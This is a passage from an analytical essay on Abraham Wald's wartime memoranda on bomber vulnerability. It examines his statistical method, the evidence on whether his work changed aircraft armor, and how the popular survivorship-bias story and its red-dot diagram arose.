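The model has as many unknowns as free shares, so it can match the data exactly. In the first raid, q = .851 and the b_j that go with it predict 320, 32, 20, 4, 2 and 2 returning planes and 20 losses, just as observed. No other values could make those counts more probable, so Wald's root is the maximum likelihood estimate if it is admissible, meaning q is between 0 and 1 and no share is negative. The root for the whole plane is always admissible if at least one damaged plane returns. The formula for separate parts can give a survival chance greater than 1, which is not a maximum likelihood estimate.

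The perfect fit is not evidence that hits act independently, because a model in which the first four hits are harmless and the fifth is fatal 91 percent of the time predicts exactly the same counts. The two models differ completely on what happens to a plane after its first hit, but data from one raid give no reason to prefer either. Casselman thinks the assumption that hits don't weaken a plane "does not seem to be far off the truth", but this is a judgment about aircraft that Wald's data can't confirm.

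Wald lets the b_j take any values, so fitting the model uses all the data and leaves none to test it. A theory of how hits are spread among planes would leave some data for a test. The simplest theory is that every plane runs the same risk and hits land independently. If 320 planes return unhit and 32 return with one hit, this theory predicts that only one or two will return with two hits, whereas Wald's example has 20. His figures are invented, but real bombers also differ in how exposed they are, so he had good reason not to rely on such a simple theory.

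Records from several raids would be more useful. Each raid gives a separate version of the basic equation, and if the planes and the enemy's guns are similar, the unknown Q_i are the same in all of them. If hits are independent, every raid should give about the same q, but if hits weaken planes, raids with more hits per plane should tend to give a lower one. With five raids that had different distributions of hits, an analyst could in principle solve for Q_1 to Q_5 separately, though the confidence limits in Part VI suggest that the raids would have to be very large.

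### Wald's limits as partial identification

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the most cautious form of partial identification, which Manski proposed in 1989. The researcher assumes nothing about the missing cases, so all of them or none of them could have the trait being measured. When the quantity being estimated is a share of the whole population, the range of possible values is as wide as the proportion of cases that are missing.

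For example, of 400 planes, 60 returned with damage and 20 are missing. The share that took at least one hit is therefore between 15 percent (60 planes), if none of the missing planes were hit, and 20 percent (80 planes), if all of them were. The range is 5 percentage points wide, which is the share of planes lost.

Wald assumes that every missing plane was hit, which puts the share of all planes that were hit at exactly 20 percent. A researcher could also get a single answer by assuming that the missing planes were hit at the same rate as the 380 that returned, of which 60, or 15.8 percent, had damage. That assumption builds survivorship bias into the estimate, and Wald's is much more plausible for aircraft lost in combat.

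*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* places most research on partial identification between these extremes, where assumptions are strong enough to narrow the range of possible values but too weak to give a single one. Wald's assumptions in Parts II to IV are of this kind. He first assumes that hits never make a plane stronger, which gives a wide range. He then limits how quickly hits weaken the plane, which gives a narrower range that is only as believable as the λs that set this limit.

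Fe also uses a modern method that treats a hit to a particular area, such as the tail, like a medical treatment and looks for limits on its average effect on survival. This effect differs from Wald's Q_i, which is the chance of surviving a given number of hits anywhere on the plane. Fe overstates the role of sequential analysis by calling it crucial to this work. In the memoranda, Wald works from the record of a completed raid and never has to decide when to stop collecting data. Wald was also less wary of single-value estimates than Fe suggests, since the numerical examples in Parts I, V and VIII all produce them.

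### Use in Korea and Vietnam

The evidence that anyone applied the method to real combat is a single remark about Korea and Vietnam in DePoy's covering note to Wald's memoranda, where he also calls the method "still relevant". The Center for Naval Analyses has the same wording on its web page for the reprint, so the page is not independent confirmation.

DePoy was in a good position to know, but he names no study, aircraft or result, and doesn't say whether the analysts assumed independence or used Wald's wider limits. His note is good evidence that people found the method usable, but showing that it was accurate would require comparing its estimates with independent evidence, such as firing trials or wreckage.

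## What the memoranda recommended and how the armor story arose

In the popular story, officers show Wald where the bullet holes are on returning bombers and ask how much armor to add there. Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines aren't coming back. In *Survivorship bias* (2019), a blog post that credits Jordan Ellenberg's book *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), Wald answers that the armor goes "where the bullet holes aren't: on the engines". Some versions add that the military followed his advice and that this saved crews.

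### The sentence about armor

Wald comes closest to recommending armor at the end of the worked example in Part VIII. After listing the two highest vulnerabilities in a hypothetical raid of 634 planes, he writes that these and other conclusions from the table "can be used as guides for locating protective armor" and to predict the losses of a future mission. He doesn't prescribe armor for any aircraft, and the memoranda describe no meeting with officers and no plan to armor the parts with the most holes.

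If planners expected the next mission to take 100 flak hits and 20 cannon hits, they could use the figures in Part VIII to predict losses of 100 × .045 + 20 × .175, or eight planes.

Deciding where to put armor takes more information. Armor is heavy, and it does little good on parts that bullets seldom strike or where they would pierce any plate a bomber could carry. In the raid with 359 survivors, engine hits account for about 29 of the 41 losses. The engines cover 35 square feet, so that is about .8 losses per square foot, compared with .3 for the fuel system, .1 for the fuselage and .03 for the other parts. If armor weighed the same per square foot and worked equally well everywhere, the engines would come first. But Wald's example has no data on what armor weighs or what it stops, so his results can guide the placement of armor but not settle it.

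In a sentence in Part VIII, Wald suggests a military use for the results, though he is only remarking on what the method could do. Casselman's statement that Wald "says nothing about what the military should do to improve things" is therefore slightly too strong.

Wald may not have written the sentence. In the mathematical half of Part VIII he calls the paper "this memorandum", but the worked example refers to "the method of part VIII" as if that were a different document. The notation also changes in the example, where C_i stands for the parts of the plane and B_j for the guns. Both differences would make sense if the example began as a separate paper, by Wald or a colleague at the SRG, and an editor later joined it to the memorandum.

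### The engines in Wald's examples

The engines are the most vulnerable part in both of Wald's examples that divide the plane into parts. The made-up numbers in these examples may have been based on a real bomber, but the text doesn't say so. Part VIII introduces its result with the words "This analysis of the hypothetical data would lead to the conclusion", which falls well short of a recommendation to armor the engines.

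Many retellings also replace Wald's method with a simpler rule. Cook (2008) writes in *Selection bias and bombers* that Wald recommended more armor "where there was no damage". Mother Jones' *Counterintuitive World* (2010) likewise recommends armoring the areas that on average have no bullet holes. Wald's examples have no such areas, because every part of the plane has holes.

Armoring the part with the fewest holes wouldn't work either. That part is the fuel system in one example and the forward fuselage in the other, and the engines are more vulnerable in both. Wald's comparison with the expected number of holes points to the engines. The version in *Survivorship bias* keeps this comparison, since it counts as missing the holes that the engines would have had "if the damage had been spread equally all over the plane".

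A later aircraft, the American F-4 jet fighter, did have an area without holes. *Examine your assumptions*, citing Robert Ball's textbook on aircraft survivability, reports that F-4s that survived combat had no holes in the narrowest part of the tail, just ahead of the horizontal stabilizers. The hydraulic lines for the elevators and rudder ran close together there, so a single hit could presumably disable both. This area is also a small target, where few holes would be expected anyway, but the example is convincing because the hydraulic lines give a physical reason why planes hit there would not return.

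### Wallis's testimony

The evidence that officers wanted to armor the wrong places comes from Wallis, who published a memoir of the SRG in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1980. Casselman found two mentions of aircraft vulnerability in the memoir, neither of which names Wald. In one, Wallis says that the problem led the SRG to devise a technique based on "damage survived by our own planes". In the other, he lists his own paper, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*. The title suggests that the group wrote about applications, so the paper would be an obvious place to look for advice on armor. Casselman wonders whether such reports still exist in an archive.

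Wallis was more specific in a rejoinder to comments on the memoir, printed in the same issue. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, he writes that the military "was inclined to provide protection for those parts" that showed the most hits on returning planes. He then explains why hits on vulnerable parts are less common on surviving planes and credits Wald with methods for estimating the vulnerability of each part.

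Wallis's account directly supports the first part of the story, that the officers had a preference. It supports Wald's objection only by implication, because Wallis doesn't say that Wald argued with anyone or recommended armor. The engine appears only in a list of example parts, along with the aileron, pilot, stabilizer and elevator. Wallis says nothing about what the military did next.

As director of the SRG, Wallis was well placed to know what officers wanted. But he was writing more than 35 years later, and he joked in the memoir that he could "scarcely recall ever having had" the memory of a 37-year-old. He had obtained the group's final report from the National Archives, though, and he says reviewing the group's history had reminded him of Wald's work.

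He was also wary of legends about the SRG. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) quotes his attempt to correct one, that officials classified Wald's work and took it away from him because he had no security clearance. Wallis's account of the officers is therefore probably right in substance, but it is unclear how far their plans had gone, since "inclined" could describe a settled plan or a few remarks at a meeting.

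Casselman originally wrote that anything not in the memoir or the memoranda should count as fiction, or at best as "plausible reconstruction". After Stephen Stigler, a statistician at the University of Chicago and the son of the SRG's George Stigler, led him to the rejoinder, Casselman added a postscript calling his indignation at the internet versions "overblown". He was right to soften his view of how the story begins, but the rejoinder doesn't support its ending.

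### Whether anyone changed the armor

Outlook India reports that the Royal Air Force (RAF) "armoured up according to Wald's advice", that losses declined, and that planes hit in the newly protected places began to return. It also reports that Wald found a cannon shell in the engine to be the most dangerous hit, followed by a hit to the cockpit. Those are the two highest figures from the hypothetical raid in Part VIII, so the article presents an arithmetic exercise as a finding about British bombers. Even a real fall in losses wouldn't show that armor was responsible, because tactics, fighter escorts and enemy strength also changed during the war.

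Casselman cites no wartime record of an armor change traced to Wald. Wallis doesn't mention one in his rejoinder, and DePoy's covering note to the reprint mentions only the method's later use in Korea and Vietnam.

Bombers already had some armor before Wald wrote the memoranda, so armor around a wartime cockpit is not evidence of his influence. In a September 1942 handbook that Liu reproduces, the Luftwaffe advised its airmen to assume that every enemy plane had at least makeshift armor behind the pilot. A German-language teaching poster from 1943 shows the American B-24 bomber with armor at the cockpit and several gun turrets, where the crew sat.

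Wald may still have had influence despite the lack of a record. The National Defense Research Committee lists "the optimal defense of the airplane" among the subjects the Applied Mathematics Panel studied, so armor was within the Panel's field. Weaver, the Panel's chief, adds that its informal consulting was much more extensive than anyone had expected, but the summary volumes leave it out. Advice that Wald or Wallis gave in conversation might not appear anywhere.

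Casselman believes that the SRG hardly ever offered advice on how to apply its results, but there was at least one exception. In a passage that Liu quotes, Wallis says that several high-ranking Army officers flew to Washington during the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944 to discuss proximity fuzes, which set off a shell as it nears its target. They spent a day on the best settings for use against ground troops, then flew back to apply advice from Milton Friedman and others.

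Spoken advice about armor is therefore quite possible. But Wallis reported the result in the fuze story, and he had an equally good opportunity to do the same for Wald's work in the rejoinder. If he had known that the work changed the armor on a bomber, he would probably have said so.

### A letter about trilobites

The story reached a wider scientific audience through an argument about fossils. In 1989 Loren Babcock and Richard Robison published a paper in *Nature* on injuries to trilobites, extinct sea animals with hard outer skeletons. They found about twice as many injuries on the right side as on the left, and suggested that predators preferred to attack from the right (Cobb 2009). A Kansas Geological Survey reading list (1990) includes Stephen Stigler's letter to *Nature* among the published comments on the paper.

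Stigler raised the problem of survivorship bias. The scars came from attacks the animals had survived, so attacks on the left may have been just as common but more often fatal. If predators attacked both sides equally, twice as many scars on the right would mean a trilobite was twice as likely to survive an attack there. The scars alone can't show whether predators attacked the right side more often or trilobites survived those attacks more often. Wald faced the same problem with the holes on returning planes.

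Stigler used the planes as an illustration. In the passage quoted by Sketchplanations' *Survivorship bias*, the US military was considering heavy armor for the parts of its fighter planes that were hit most "until statisticians pointed out the fallacy of that argument". The most vulnerable part in this account is the pilot's head, and no plane returns with a serious scar there. The passage mentions neither Wald nor the engines.

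In this version, unlike in Wallis's, statisticians correct the military, and the word "until" implies that the military listened. Stigler told Casselman that his father and Wallis had both mentioned Wald's work in conversation several times, so the extra details may have come from them. They could equally be Stigler's way of making the point quickly. Either way, the letter is a secondhand account from the same small circle, so it adds little independent support to the rejoinder. Casselman suggests that it may be the origin of the later retellings.

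By the early 2000s people were telling the story with Wald as its hero, and its details kept changing. Cook has him working with data on British bombers, and Mother Jones has him advising the RAF. Neither setting fits Wallis's reference to "our own planes". People tell a similar story about the physicist Patrick Blackett and his wartime researchers in Britain, and the two may have been combined in retelling. The Blackett story can't support either version without wartime evidence of its own.

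Ellenberg's book again set the story at the SRG in New York. According to Casselman, the book includes a photograph of a page from the memoranda, so Ellenberg had evidently seen them. The engines in his version may well come from Wald's worked examples.

### The red-dot diagram

The picture that usually accompanies the story, an outline of a plane covered in red dots, is also a modern invention. Cameron Moll, who spoke at web conferences about problem solving, drew the first version around 2005. Moll writes in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes* that he "hastily plotted fictitious red dots" on the outline of a "poorly-chosen commercial aircraft".

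Liu traced the drawing to a slide that Moll showed in Dallas on September 22, 2006, under the lesson "Good designers fix problems. Great designers prevent them." Liu thinks the plane on the slide is a Douglas C-47, a military transport. On November 12, 2016, a contributor called McGeddon added a new version, showing a Lockheed Ventura, a twin-engine bomber, to Wikipedia's article on survivorship bias. McGeddon redrew it in 2021, and most people now share that version.

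Vintage Aviation News' *Making Aircraft Survivable* presents the Wikipedia picture as the graphic that Wald's wartime colleagues "came up with", but the caption below it calls the damage pattern hypothetical and Wald's report "unillustrated".

The caption gives a plane a 60 percent chance of surviving an engine hit and a chance "closer to 95%" of surviving a hit to the fuselage or fuel system. In Part V, however, the 95 percent applies only to the fuselage, and the figure for the fuel system is 85 percent. The caption also omits that these figures come from a made-up raid.

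The diagram exaggerates the pattern in Wald's data. It has no dots on the engines, as if no plane could survive a hit there. In Part V, the returning planes have 39 engine holes where about 54 would be expected. An officer looking at real damage would be more likely to see a shortfall like this than an area with no holes, and could easily miss it without knowing how many hits to expect.

Liu also points out that the diagrams put bullet marks in the area the Germans considered most vulnerable. On the B-24 poster, that area is the wing between the inner engines. The comparison is rough because the B-24 has four engines and the Ventura has two.

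The poster matters more for an assumption that Cook and Outlook India both include in the story, that enemy gunners couldn't aim at particular parts of a plane. The Germans evidently thought weak points worth teaching. If their pilots could aim at a weak point, it would take more hits than its area predicts, and an estimate based on area would understate its vulnerability. In the raid with 359 survivors, the engines make up 27 percent of the exposed area. If they had taken 35 percent of the hits, the same 39 engine holes would imply that an engine hit was fatal 53 percent of the time instead of 39 percent.
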